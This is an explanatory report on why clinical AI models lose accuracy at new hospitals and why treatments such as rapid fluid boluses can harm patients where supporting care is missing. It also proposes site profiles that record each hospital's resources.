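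The difference between a rich country and a poorer one shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop, because the British patients came from emergency departments and the Vietnamese patients from intensive care units. As Yang and colleagues point out, COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg, and the Vietnamese units had many patients with other serious infections. The model might have done just as badly in an Oxford intensive care unit. The Vietnamese data also ran to the end of 2022, two and a half years after the training data ended. The study is good evidence that a hospital should test a model before using it, but weak evidence about how a British model would do in a Vietnamese emergency department. The researchers don't list calibration among their measures, so a hospital that wanted to use the model's probabilities would need to check them separately.

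### High scores for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well at its original hospital by detecting something other than illness. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research centre with its own hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

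The network had apparently learned to recognize the hospital. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so much of the 0.931 on the combined images came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. In a separate test, a network correctly identified each image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time.

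Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by building training sets in which 5% of images overall showed pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied. When one hospital had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the network did better on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. When both had the same rate, it did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals.

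Their calibration was worse than their AUROCs suggest. In a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, a well-calibrated model follows a line with a slope of 1. The network trained at Mount Sinai had a tolerable AUROC of 0.717 at the NIH, but its slope there was 0.047. When its predicted risk rose by 10 percentage points, the actual rate of pneumonia rose by only about half a point.

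Hospital records allow a similar shortcut. A doctor who suspects a serious illness orders tests, and a model can learn from the order instead of the patient's condition. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. These models had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet they came close to published results for models that used the full record. Such a model could easily fail at a clinic with no laboratory, where the absence of a test order doesn't mean the patient is well.

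The best-known failure of this sort involved a model from Epic Systems that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

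Part of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The stricter definition is more useful to a hospital, because a warning about sepsis that doctors are already treating adds very little.

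*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of Epic's sepsis model, from worse than chance to as good as Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One hospital's test result, good or bad, therefore can't settle whether a model will work at the next hospital.

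In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. All four systems had tuned it beforehand, so the study can't show how well it would have performed without local data.

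Even after tuning, the sites needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. The model did worst at Michigan, a large academic centre, and best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital. Wong and colleagues suspect that academic centres have more complicated patients whose sepsis starts later in their stay. A model may work better at a less prestigious hospital, at least when every hospital has the data to tune it.

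The availability of lab results also limited this test. Epic advises hospitals not to use the scores from a patient's first hour if the results of a complete blood count, a basic laboratory test, aren't yet available. The researchers therefore excluded from the AUROCs any patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If large American hospitals can't always get a blood count within an hour, the share of patients without one could be much larger at a clinic that sends its samples to another town.

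### Validation work in 2025 and 2026

Many developers still don't test their models at other sites. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found that 45% had validated their models only internally, on data from the same source. In 51 studies (4.8%), researchers combined data from a prospective cohort or trial with a test at another site or in a later period. Only two studies aimed solely to test an existing model. Few studies reported calibration.

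When researchers do test a model at a new site, its performance usually falls moderately. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found 27 that had used data from an outside centre. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and in a quarter of cases by about 12 points or more. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), the AUROC dropped from 0.794 to 0.717 on outside data. Some of that drop may have come from comparing laboratory diagnoses with self-reported diabetes.

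Missing inputs can do more damage, and even a well-equipped hospital's records can lack some that a particular model needs. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a test of models for chronic kidney disease on MIMIC, a Boston hospital dataset used to develop many medical models. MIMIC lacked seven of the inputs, so the researchers filled in estimates. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58. Established kidney models have reached 0.80 to 0.90 in studies that measured the inputs, though the comparison is loose because the models and patients differed.

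A better algorithm may not make predictions hold at a new site. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models that predict childhood anaemia in 16 countries, training each on 15 countries and testing it on the one left out. The results varied more between countries than between models. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that ten models lost little accuracy at an unfamiliar British hospital group but did poorly on images from abroad.

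Models sometimes work well far from where they were trained, though. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) tested models that diagnose and grade prostate cancer from images of tissue samples. Trained only on Scandinavian data, the models did about as well as experienced specialist pathologists on samples from Iraqi patients, even with images from a cheap, compact scanner. A hospital that assumed the models were biased because they were foreign would have lost a good tool by rejecting them, or wasted money by retraining them before testing them.

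When performance falls, the remedy depends on the cause. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to estimate how closely each new patient resembles the patients in the development data. At one hospital, much of the prediction model's apparent failure came from unfamiliar kinds of patients. It remained reliable for familiar kinds, so the hospital might still use it for some patients. At another hospital, a larger gap remained even among similar patients, so the model was probably less reliable than it had seemed. A similar analysis could help interpret the Vietnamese results, since those patients were much sicker than the ones in the training data.

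Small clinics may not have enough cases to run the test. Among the 3,807 Indiana X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study, only 39 showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A rural clinic might need years to collect that many cases, so it would probably have to pool its records with those of similar clinics.

### What old records can't reveal

Old records contain only what a site managed to record, so a test on them can miss problems that arise when health workers collect the data. Google encountered several such problems in Thailand with a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020 that it could in principle return a result within ten minutes,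 while patients might otherwise wait ten weeks for a specialist.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The developers had designed the system to reject photographs too poor to read safely. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reports a range of 8% to 39%. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system had to upload each photograph. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

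Patients whose photographs were rejected as blurred had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, particularly when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. The team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

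The system's readings remained accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Specificity was nearly the same. Price's exception for eye photographs seems to have been right about reading them but not about taking them.

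A hospital can look for such problems with a silent run, in which the model processes current patients' data without affecting their care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a silent run at 12 screening sites in London. During the run, researchers checked that the software worked with the clinics' systems, watched for changes in the incoming images and adjusted the threshold. A silent run would probably have exposed the dark photographs and slow connections in Thailand. It wouldn't have shown how patients coped with the extra journeys, because clinics wouldn't have sent anyone elsewhere based on the model's results.

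An accurate prediction also does not show that the recommended action is possible. The Thai system could correctly identify someone who needed a retina specialist, but Thailand had only about 200 such specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. A correct referral counts as a success in accuracy figures even if the patient never gets an appointment.

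## When an available treatment is harmful without supporting care

A hospital can have everything a recommendation calls for and still harm the patient by following it. Price's example of chemotherapy without oncology nurses was hypothetical, but two randomized trials in African hospitals provide evidence about a much simpler treatment, fluid run quickly into a vein.

Neither trial involved AI, but a medical AI trained on rich-country guidelines would have recommended the treatment. In shock, the circulation delivers too little blood to the organs, and doctors in rich countries have long responded with a *bolus*, a large amount of fluid given quickly. When the first trial began, children's life-support courses recommended up to 60 ml per kilogram of body weight within 15 minutes, according to Imperial College London's handout on the trial, *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children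 with Severe Infection*. Children who didn't respond were supposed to go to intensive care for a ventilator and drugs to support the heart. The African hospitals had the fluid, and in both trials the patients who got more of it died more often.

### FEAST: rapid fluid for severely ill children

Kathryn Maitland and colleagues ran the Fluid Expansion as Supportive Therapy (FEAST) trial at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and published the results in *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011). The children were between two months and 12 years old, and all had a feverish illness severe enough to affect their consciousness or breathing, along with at least one sign of poor circulation, such as a weak pulse. Staff treated them on general wards, where they could pump air into a child's lungs by hand for a short time but had no ventilators.

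The researchers randomly assigned 3,141 children to a bolus of saline, a bolus of albumin (a protein solution) or no bolus. They set the initial bolus at 20 ml per kilogram and later raised it to 40. The children without a bolus had only a slow drip of 4 ml per kilogram an hour. Every child got antibiotics, and those who needed malaria drugs or blood got them. The trial also trained the staff and supplied monitors for oxygen and blood pressure, so care was probably better than these wards could usually offer.

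The researchers had planned to enrol 3,600 children, but the trial's safety committee recommended stopping early. Within 48 hours, 10.5% of the children given a bolus had died, compared with 7.3% of the others. If the death rate had been 7.3% in both groups, about 68 fewer children would have died.

The result doesn't apply to every child in shock. The researchers excluded children with gastroenteritis, who may have lost a lot of fluid, and children with severe malnutrition. They gave boluses to all 29 children with very low blood pressure, and 18 of them died. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the fluid helped or hurt them.

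### A sepsis protocol for adults in Zambia

Andrews, Semler and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults*, tested a fuller package at a 1,500-bed national referral hospital. Their 209 patients had sepsis and low blood pressure, about 90% had HIV, and most were malnourished. An earlier trial at the hospital had suggested that fluid might harm patients with both low oxygen and very fast breathing, so the researchers excluded them.

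Patients on the protocol received two litres of fluid in the first hour and up to two more over the next four hours. After each litre, a nurse or investigator checked the patient's oxygen level, breathing rate and neck-vein pressure, and stopped the fluid if any of them had worsened beyond a set limit. If blood pressure was still low after two litres, the patient received dopamine, a *vasopressor* (a drug that raises blood pressure). The protocol also recommended transfusions for severe anaemia. In the comparison group, the patients' own doctors made these decisions, and fewer than half of the patients received any bolus. Over six hours, the median patient received 3.5 litres of fluid on the protocol and 2.0 litres under usual care.

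| Group | Patients | Early deaths (FEAST: within 48 hours; Zambia: in hospital) | Dead at about four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAST, albumin bolus | 1,050 | 111 (10.6%) | 12.2% |
| FEAST, saline bolus | 1,047 | 110 (10.5%) | 12.0% |
| FEAST, no bolus | 1,044 | 76 (7.3%) | 8.7% |
| Zambia, sepsis protocol | 106 | 51 (48.1%) | 67.0% |
| Zambia, usual care | 103 | 34 (33.0%) | 45.3% |

The Zambian trial was small and took place at one hospital, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in hospital deaths runs from 2 to 28 percentage points.

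A dedicated nurse measured these patients' vital signs every hour for six hours, which was closer monitoring than the hospital normally provided. In 32 of the 106 protocol patients, staff stopped the fluid early because breathing or oxygen had worsened. There was little more they could do, because the intensive care unit had so little room that 208 of the 209 patients stayed on ordinary wards without ventilators.

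In both trials the treatment appeared to work at first. After an hour, the signs of poor circulation had cleared in 43% of the FEAST children given a bolus and in 32% of those not given one. In Zambia, blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, fell further in patients on the protocol. A health worker judging by the first hours of a patient's chart would have concluded that the fluid helped, and a program trained on those hours would have produced the same conclusion.

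### Competing explanations

*Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation* (Levin, Cunnington and colleagues, 2019) reports that many emergency doctors in Europe and North America discount FEAST as a result peculiar to Africa. These doctors argue that ventilators and heart drugs can make up for any harm the fluid does. The Zambian results fit this view fairly well. Breathing worsened in 36% of patients on the protocol and 22% of the others. In similar trials in rich countries, 30 to 70% of patients had a ventilator.

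FEAST is a less clear example. For *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, Maitland, George and colleagues (2013) had reviewers classify the deaths without knowing which treatment each child had received. The clearest difference was in collapse of the circulation, which killed 4.6% of the children given a bolus and 2.6% of the others. The researchers had expected the extra deaths to come from fluid in the lungs or swelling of the brain, but deaths from breathing problems differed less, at 2.2% and 1.3%. Ventilators alone might not have saved many of these children. But intensive care also provides drugs to support the heart, and Maitland and colleagues suggest that rapid fluid may create the need for them.

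Levin and colleagues reanalysed the same trial and found that boluses worsened breathing and brain function after an hour, while circulation improved. By the next day the children's blood was also more acidic, which they attribute to the chloride in both fluids. In their statistical model, these changes accounted for the extra deaths. The two analyses, which share an author, may be compatible, since one examined how children died and the other how their condition changed beforehand. If chloride contributed to the deaths, some of the harm comes from the fluid itself and could occur anywhere.

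Differences between patients are another possible explanation. In FEAST, 57% of the children had malaria and 32% had severe anaemia, but boluses did similar harm in children without either condition. The only subgroup that stood out was children who arrived with low oxygen. Boluses seemed to do them less harm, even though doctors would have worried about them most. Maitland and colleagues think this could be chance. HIV is harder to rule out as an explanation in Zambia, where only 22 patients were not known to have it. Malnutrition may also have mattered there.

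Dopamine probably isn't the main explanation for the extra deaths in the protocol group. It was the only vasopressor the Zambian doctors had, and it works less well than the usual choice, norepinephrine. But the protocol group had about 16 more deaths than it would have had at the usual-care rate, and only 15 more of its patients received dopamine at any point, so the drug would have had to kill nearly all of them to explain the difference.

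Rapid fluid may also be harmful in rich hospitals, where supportive care could mask the harm. FEAST is the only randomized trial to compare boluses with no bolus, so there is little direct evidence. CLOVERS, an American trial of 1,563 adults, compared using vasopressors early with giving more fluid first. It found no difference in deaths by 90 days, according to Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* describes a European trial that enrolled only patients who had already received at least a litre of fluid. Such trials can't show what would happen without the initial fluid.

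Some African evidence suggests the opposite. At a referral hospital in Rwanda, staff learned to deliver a bundle of sepsis treatments that included 30 ml of fluid per kilogram. *Compliance with the 2021 surviving sepsis campaign Hour-1 Bundle* reports that mortality fell, even after adjustment for how sick the patients were. But the study didn't assign treatment at random, and it can't separate the effect of the fluid from that of the rest of the bundle.

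FEAST is strong evidence that rapid fluid caused deaths in hospitals like these, and the Zambian trial supports it, but neither can establish why. Malaria and anaemia look like poor explanations for the FEAST result. A lack of intensive care is a plausible explanation, but no trial has randomly assigned boluses in both hospitals with intensive care and hospitals without it. Levin and colleagues doubt that anyone will run the necessary trials, because ethics committees in Africa are unlikely to allow more boluses and those in rich countries are unlikely to let doctors withhold them.

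### Carrying a result from one hospital to another

A treatment effect is *transportable* if researchers can use measurements from one site to work out the effect at another. To do so, they have to adjust for everything that both changes the effect and differs between the sites. They divide patients into groups and take a weighted average:

effect at the new site = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of patients at the new site)

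Researchers often group patients by age or illness when they estimate a treatment's average effect, but they should also group them by access to supporting care. For example, a treatment might lower the risk of death by 5 percentage points in patients who can have a ventilator if they need one, but raise it by 3 points in patients who can't. At a hospital that can offer a ventilator to 90% of its patients, the average effect is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 3 = −4.2 points, or about four lives saved per 100 patients. At a hospital that can offer one to only 10%, it is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 3 = +2.2 points, or about two extra deaths per 100 patients. The treatment reduces deaths overall only where more than 37.5% of patients could have a ventilator.

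This calculation requires the treatment's effect both with and without access to a ventilator. If every patient in the original trial had access to one, the researchers measured only the effect with access, −5. Suppose the effect without access could be anywhere from −5 to +10. The effect at the second hospital could then be anywhere from −5 to +8.5, which is too wide a range to support a recommendation. Matching patients by age or severity wouldn't narrow that range, because all the matched patients would still have had access to a ventilator.

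The early evidence for fluid boluses in children could not show what a bolus does on a ward without heart drugs. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* describes that evidence as largely expert opinion, based on two groups of patients at a single specialist centre. Maitland and colleagues add that the groups had 34 and 91 children, all of whom had lived long enough to reach intensive care and were on heart drugs.

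FEAST has the opposite gap, since none of its hospitals had intensive care. Its results therefore can't show that a London hospital should stop giving boluses. Combining the two sources doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in their patients as well as in the care provided.

External validation won't reveal this kind of error. Even if a model had identified every child in shock at the FEAST hospitals, with perfect discrimination and calibration, the standard treatment would still have raised those children's risk of death. A hospital's past records also don't reliably show whether fluid helps, because doctors tend to give more of it to sicker patients.

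### What sepsis guidelines now recommend

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a project of the American-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and its European counterpart, published new guidelines for adults and children in 2026. The children's edition is *resource-stratified*, meaning that it gives different recommendations for different levels of available resources. Tissieres, Weiss and Kissoon (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign International Guidelines for the Management of Sepsis*, list three recommendations on boluses:

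| Patient and setting | Fluid in the first hour | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, intensive care available | Up to 40–60 ml/kg in boluses | Low |
| Sepsis without low blood pressure, no intensive care | No bolus, only maintenance fluid | High |
| Septic shock with low blood pressure, no intensive care | Up to 40 ml/kg in boluses | Low |

The recommendation against boluses is the only one in the children's guideline with a "high" rating, presumably because of FEAST. The advice for children with low blood pressure has much less evidence behind it, since all such children in FEAST received boluses.

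Software could easily apply these rules if it had data on whether intensive care was available. The guideline applies this condition to the health system as a whole, which could cause errors in a program. The Zambian hospital had an intensive care unit, so a record of its facilities would have listed intensive care as available, although only one patient in the trial got a bed there.

The adult guideline doesn't divide its fluid recommendation in this way. On low-certainty evidence, it suggests giving at least 30 ml per kilogram within three hours to any adult whose sepsis has impaired the circulation. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the official list of recommendations, adds that clinicians should consider the context and reassess the patient often. The full guideline's explanatory text warns that too much fluid is riskier where breathing support is scarce, but a program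 that retrieved only the recommendation and its remarks would miss this warning.

Prescott and colleagues defend the 30 ml by arguing that the trials that found harm in low-resource settings generally used far more. They estimate that the Zambian patients received at least 70 ml per kilogram on the protocol and about 50 under usual care, though these figures are approximate because the hospital measured arm circumference instead of weight. The trial therefore didn't compare 30 ml with a smaller volume. Their argument is less convincing for FEAST, which used less fluid. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* reports a median bolus of 20 ml per kilogram and a median total of 38 ml within four hours, although doses for small children and adults aren't directly comparable.

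*ESICM 2025 guideline on fluid therapy in adult critically ill patients*, a summary of European advice, reports that the panel suggested up to the same 30 ml per kilogram, adjusted to the patient, and urged caution with large volumes in resource-limited settings. A clinic without ventilators would be safer with a program that treated 30 ml per kilogram as a point at which to stop and reassess, rather than as a minimum.

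Vasopressors raise a similar problem. The adult guideline suggests starting them through an ordinary drip, usually in the arm, instead of waiting for a doctor to place a line in a large central vein. If the drug leaks out of the vein, it can kill the surrounding tissue. Prescott and colleagues point out that the studies showing ordinary drips to be safe for this generally had staff who checked the drip often and treated leaks, and they advise caution where staff can't do that.

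### A supporting-care checklist

Developers could attach a short set of questions to every treatment their software might recommend. The answers below draw on the Zambian protocol and the 2026 guidelines.

| Question | Rapid fluid for sepsis | Vasopressor through an ordinary drip |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Breathing worsens, or the circulation collapses hours later | The drug leaks and damages tissue |
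| What must staff monitor? | Oxygen level, breathing rate, blood pressure | The drip site and blood pressure |
| Who will do it? | A nurse or doctor with time to return to this patient | Someone who can recognize a leak |
| How often? | After each litre in adults or each bolus in children, then hourly | Frequently; safety protocols vary |
| What result should make them act? | In Zambia, a 3-point fall in oxygen level or 5 more breaths a minute | Any sign of a leak |
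| What rescue is needed? | Oxygen, a ventilator, drugs to support the heart | Treatment for the leak and another way to give the drug |

The measurements have to detect the harm the treatment can cause. In Zambia, staff stopped the fluid in only 9 patients because of neck-vein pressure, but in 32 because of breathing and oxygen measurements. Monitoring also has to last long enough. The extra deaths from circulatory collapse in FEAST peaked between 2 and 11 hours after the bolus, so the six hours of hourly checks in the Zambian trial may be too short.

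Someone has to answer these questions for the current shift. Surveys can show in general which hospitals can deliver sepsis care, but not whether tonight's nurse has 10 patients or 60. At an Ethiopian hospital, a sepsis protocol designed for local conditions failed to reduce deaths. *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes* cites the unreliable supply of essential resources as a main reason staff carried it out poorly.

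A missing item shouldn't automatically rule out a treatment. The children's guideline still suggests boluses for a child with dangerously low blood pressure in a place without intensive care, because doing nothing may be worse. But the software should tell the health worker what is missing and compare the risks of giving the treatment without it to the risks of the alternatives.

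## Recording what a site has and what a system needs

Software can only warn a health worker about missing supporting care if someone has recorded what the site has. A *site profile* is a structured record of what a site can provide, how reliably and at what cost. Developers also need a matching record of what each recommended action requires. The software can then compare the two before it gives advice, for instance by including the profile in a language model's instructions.

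### What to put in a site profile

Nobody could keep a list of everything in a hospital, so it makes sense to start with the actions the software might recommend and identify what each one requires. Baelani, Jochberger and colleagues (2011) did this for the then-current Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines in *Availability of critical care resources to treat patients with severe sepsis*. They agreed on the facilities, drugs, equipment and disposable supplies that each recommendation needed, and wrote a 74-item questionnaire for anaesthesia staff.

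Their questionnaire covered only material resources. A health worker also has to know whether anyone on duty can use them and whether the patient can pay. The table lists the fields a fuller profile would need, with invented examples of entries that are true but misleading.

| Field | What to record | A true entry that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Form, strength, stock, recent shortages | "Amoxicillin: yes", when only adult capsules are left |
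| Tests | Laboratory hours, time from sample to result | "Blood culture: yes", when most patients go home before the result |
| Equipment | Number in working order, date of last check | "Ventilator: yes", when another patient is always on it |
| Staff | Who can do each task on each shift | "Caesarean section: yes", when the surgeon works weekdays only |
| Price | What the patient pays, after any insurance | "CT scan: yes", at a month's wages |
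| Referral | Travel time by transport that patients can get | "Referral hospital: 40 km", on a road that floods |
| Follow-up | Share of patients who return, ways to reach the others | "Weekly clinic: yes", when a third of patients come back |
| Power and internet | Hours a day, length of cuts, backup supply | "Electricity: yes", when cuts outlast the battery |

The referral field can determine whether a system is worth having. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that separates strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding. It performed well at deciding which patients should go by air ambulance, but the paper points out that it would change little in a region without helicopters. The last field determines which software a clinic can run as well as which machines. Developers can design mobile phone tools to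 work offline, so a clinic with a poor connection may still be able to use some of them.

Each entry also needs a date, the name of whoever supplied it, and an "unknown" option. More than a fifth of Baelani and colleagues' African respondents didn't know whether their hospital had piperacillin or a carbapenem, which are antibiotics for serious infections. In a pilot test, the researchers asked five staff members at each of two hospitals about the same items. Agreement was good but not complete, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Someone building a profile would do better to ask the pharmacist about drugs and the laboratory about tests than to send one person the whole form.

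### How detailed the profile should be

A profile can describe a country, a tier of facility (such as all district hospitals), an individual facility, or what is on the shelves today. A more detailed profile is more accurate but takes more work to maintain.

| Level | Accuracy | Upkeep | Risk of going stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Low, because hospitals differ so much | One record for thousands of sites | Low |
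| Facility tier | Fair for staff and equipment, if facilities meet the official standard | A few records per country | Low to moderate |
| Individual facility | Good for equipment, staff, distance and price | A visit or questionnaire, perhaps once a year | High for drugs and supplies |
| Today's stock | Best, if staff keep it up | Daily entries or an automatic feed | Very high, within days |

The sepsis survey shows that the broad levels miss large differences between hospitals. Among respondents in sub-Saharan Africa, the middle half could carry out between 56% and 86% of the guideline's recommendations. In South Africa, Mauritius and North Africa, the range was 71% to 95%, though only 15 respondents came from those countries. The ranges overlap so much that a profile based on region would misdescribe many hospitals. A richer hospital may also lack something a poorer one has. The thick blood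 film, a microscope test for malaria, was always available to 97% of the African respondents and to 80% of those in high-income countries.

Even a profile of an individual hospital can be too coarse if it records each medicine with only a "yes" or "no". Only one African respondent never had the newer cephalosporins, a common group of antibiotics, but 22% had them only sometimes.

Daily stock records solve this problem only while they are fresh. Suppose a drug is in stock on 90% of days and shortages last 10 days on average. Suppose also that a shortage is as likely to end on one day as on any other, and that the same is true of the periods between shortages. If staff recorded the drug as out of stock *t* days ago, the chance that it is in stock now is

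0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/9))

This gives a 49% chance that the drug is available after a week and an 87% chance after a month. With no record, the best estimate would be 90%, so the month-old entry adds almost no information. Software that still treated the drug as missing after a month would usually restrict its advice needlessly. Estimates based on old entries should therefore move toward the long-run average over time, instead of staying fixed until someone corrects the entry.

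A site can update different fields at different rates. The distance to the next hospital may need checking only when a road closes, while the staff rota changes every week or month. For a drug that is only sometimes in stock, it may be easiest to ask the health worker at the time, and only when the answer would change the recommendation.

### Records that already exist

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a Model List of Essential Medicines, which most countries use as a basis for their own lists. It has a core part for basic health systems and a complementary part for medicines that need specialist care, monitoring or diagnosis, so the complementary part is a rough guide to which drugs need supporting care. But the list sets out what health systems ought to have, and a clinic may have run out of any drug on it.

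WHO's companion list of essential diagnostics separates tests that a site can do without a laboratory from those that need one. This division would be a useful starting point for a tier-level profile. The list covers tests on samples such as blood and urine, so it leaves out X-rays and ultrasound. It also can't show how long a particular clinic waits for a result.

Facility surveys come closer to describing real sites. In WHO's Service Availability and Readiness Assessment and its successor, the Harmonized Health Facility Assessment, surveyors visit health facilities and record which of a standard set of medicines, equipment, tests and amenities are there that day. Countries may go years between surveys and often include only a sample of facilities, so many clinics have no entry. The surveys are also better at counting staff than at establishing which skills are available overnight.

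Stock management systems hold more recent data. Pharmacists and storekeepers use them to record what a facility has received, what it has used and what remains, often in monthly reports. These systems track supplies, not care, so a vasopressor appears in them even if nobody on the ward can monitor the drip. They may also miss drugs that patients buy at a nearby private pharmacy, which would make a feasible treatment look unavailable.

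FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format for exchanging data between health software. It has record types for places, their services and opening hours, staff roles and devices, and its fifth version, released in 2023, added types for stock. A developer can use it to write one program that reads profiles from many hospitals. But each hospital still has to supply the data, and many run older versions. Price, follow-up and the skills of the night shift will probably remain the hardest fields to fill from existing records, so most sites would need a local person to supply them.

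### What surveys of African hospitals found

Baelani and colleagues handed out their questionnaire at an anaesthesia congress in Nairobi in September 2009. They counted an item only if it was "always" available. By that standard, four of the 263 respondents who worked in Africa (1.5%) had everything they needed to carry out the full sepsis guideline, compared with 36 of the 44 respondents from high-income countries (82%).

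The 1.5% makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was, because it excludes every hospital that didn't always have activated protein C, a drug that its maker withdrew in 2011 after a trial found that it didn't reduce deaths. Only 15 African respondents always had it. But counting only the guideline's strong recommendations, which don't include this drug, raised the share only to 5.7%. The true share across Africa was probably even lower, because 44% of the African respondents worked at university teaching hospitals and all of them had been able to attend an international congress.

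The median African respondent could nevertheless carry out 73% of the recommendations. Of the African respondents, 94% always had oxygen and 97% always had adrenaline, but only 47% always had noradrenaline (another name for norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor) and 26% a lactate test. Software should check each recommendation separately, because checking only whether a hospital can follow the whole guideline would rule out nearly all of these hospitals.

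More recently, *The African Critical Illness Outcomes Study (ACIOS)* (Baker, Scribante and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 20,000 adult inpatients in late 2023 at 180 hospitals in 22 African countries and territories, and 173 of the hospitals reported on their resources. Its list had 67 resources for essential emergency and critical care, meaning basic treatment such as oxygen and fluids that staff can give on an ordinary ward. The median hospital always had 54 of them, and 13 hospitals (7.5%) had all 67. This list is much more basic than the full sepsis guideline, so the rise from 1.5% to 7.5% isn't evidence of progress.

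Only 18% of hospitals had all the listed consumables and 22.5% had all the training, while about 70% had all the listed human resources. A profile that recorded doctors, nurses and large machines but not disposable supplies would have missed the most common shortage.

Having a resource also doesn't guarantee that a patient gets it. Among 1,148 patients who were critically ill because of their breathing or oxygen level, 48.5% were receiving oxygen when the investigators saw them. A lack of oxygen may not fully explain this, since someone also has to notice the patient and connect the supply. Of the critically ill patients, 69% were on general wards. The median hospital had 265 standard beds and 7 intensive care beds, so a site's profile should record how often an intensive care bed is free.

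### Why availability should be a probability

A treatment often needs several items at once. If it needs six, each in stock on 90% of days, and shortages are independent of one another, all six will be available on only about 53% of days (0.9⁶). A manager who checks the items one by one may therefore overestimate how well prepared the site is.

Real shortages are rarely independent. When a delivery truck breaks down, a clinic may run out of everything it was carrying. Suppose such a failure empties the shelves on 5% of days, and on the other days each item is independently in stock about 94.7% of the time. Each item is still available on 90% of days, because 0.95 × 0.947 is 0.90, but all six are now available together on 0.95 × 0.947⁶ of days, or 69%.

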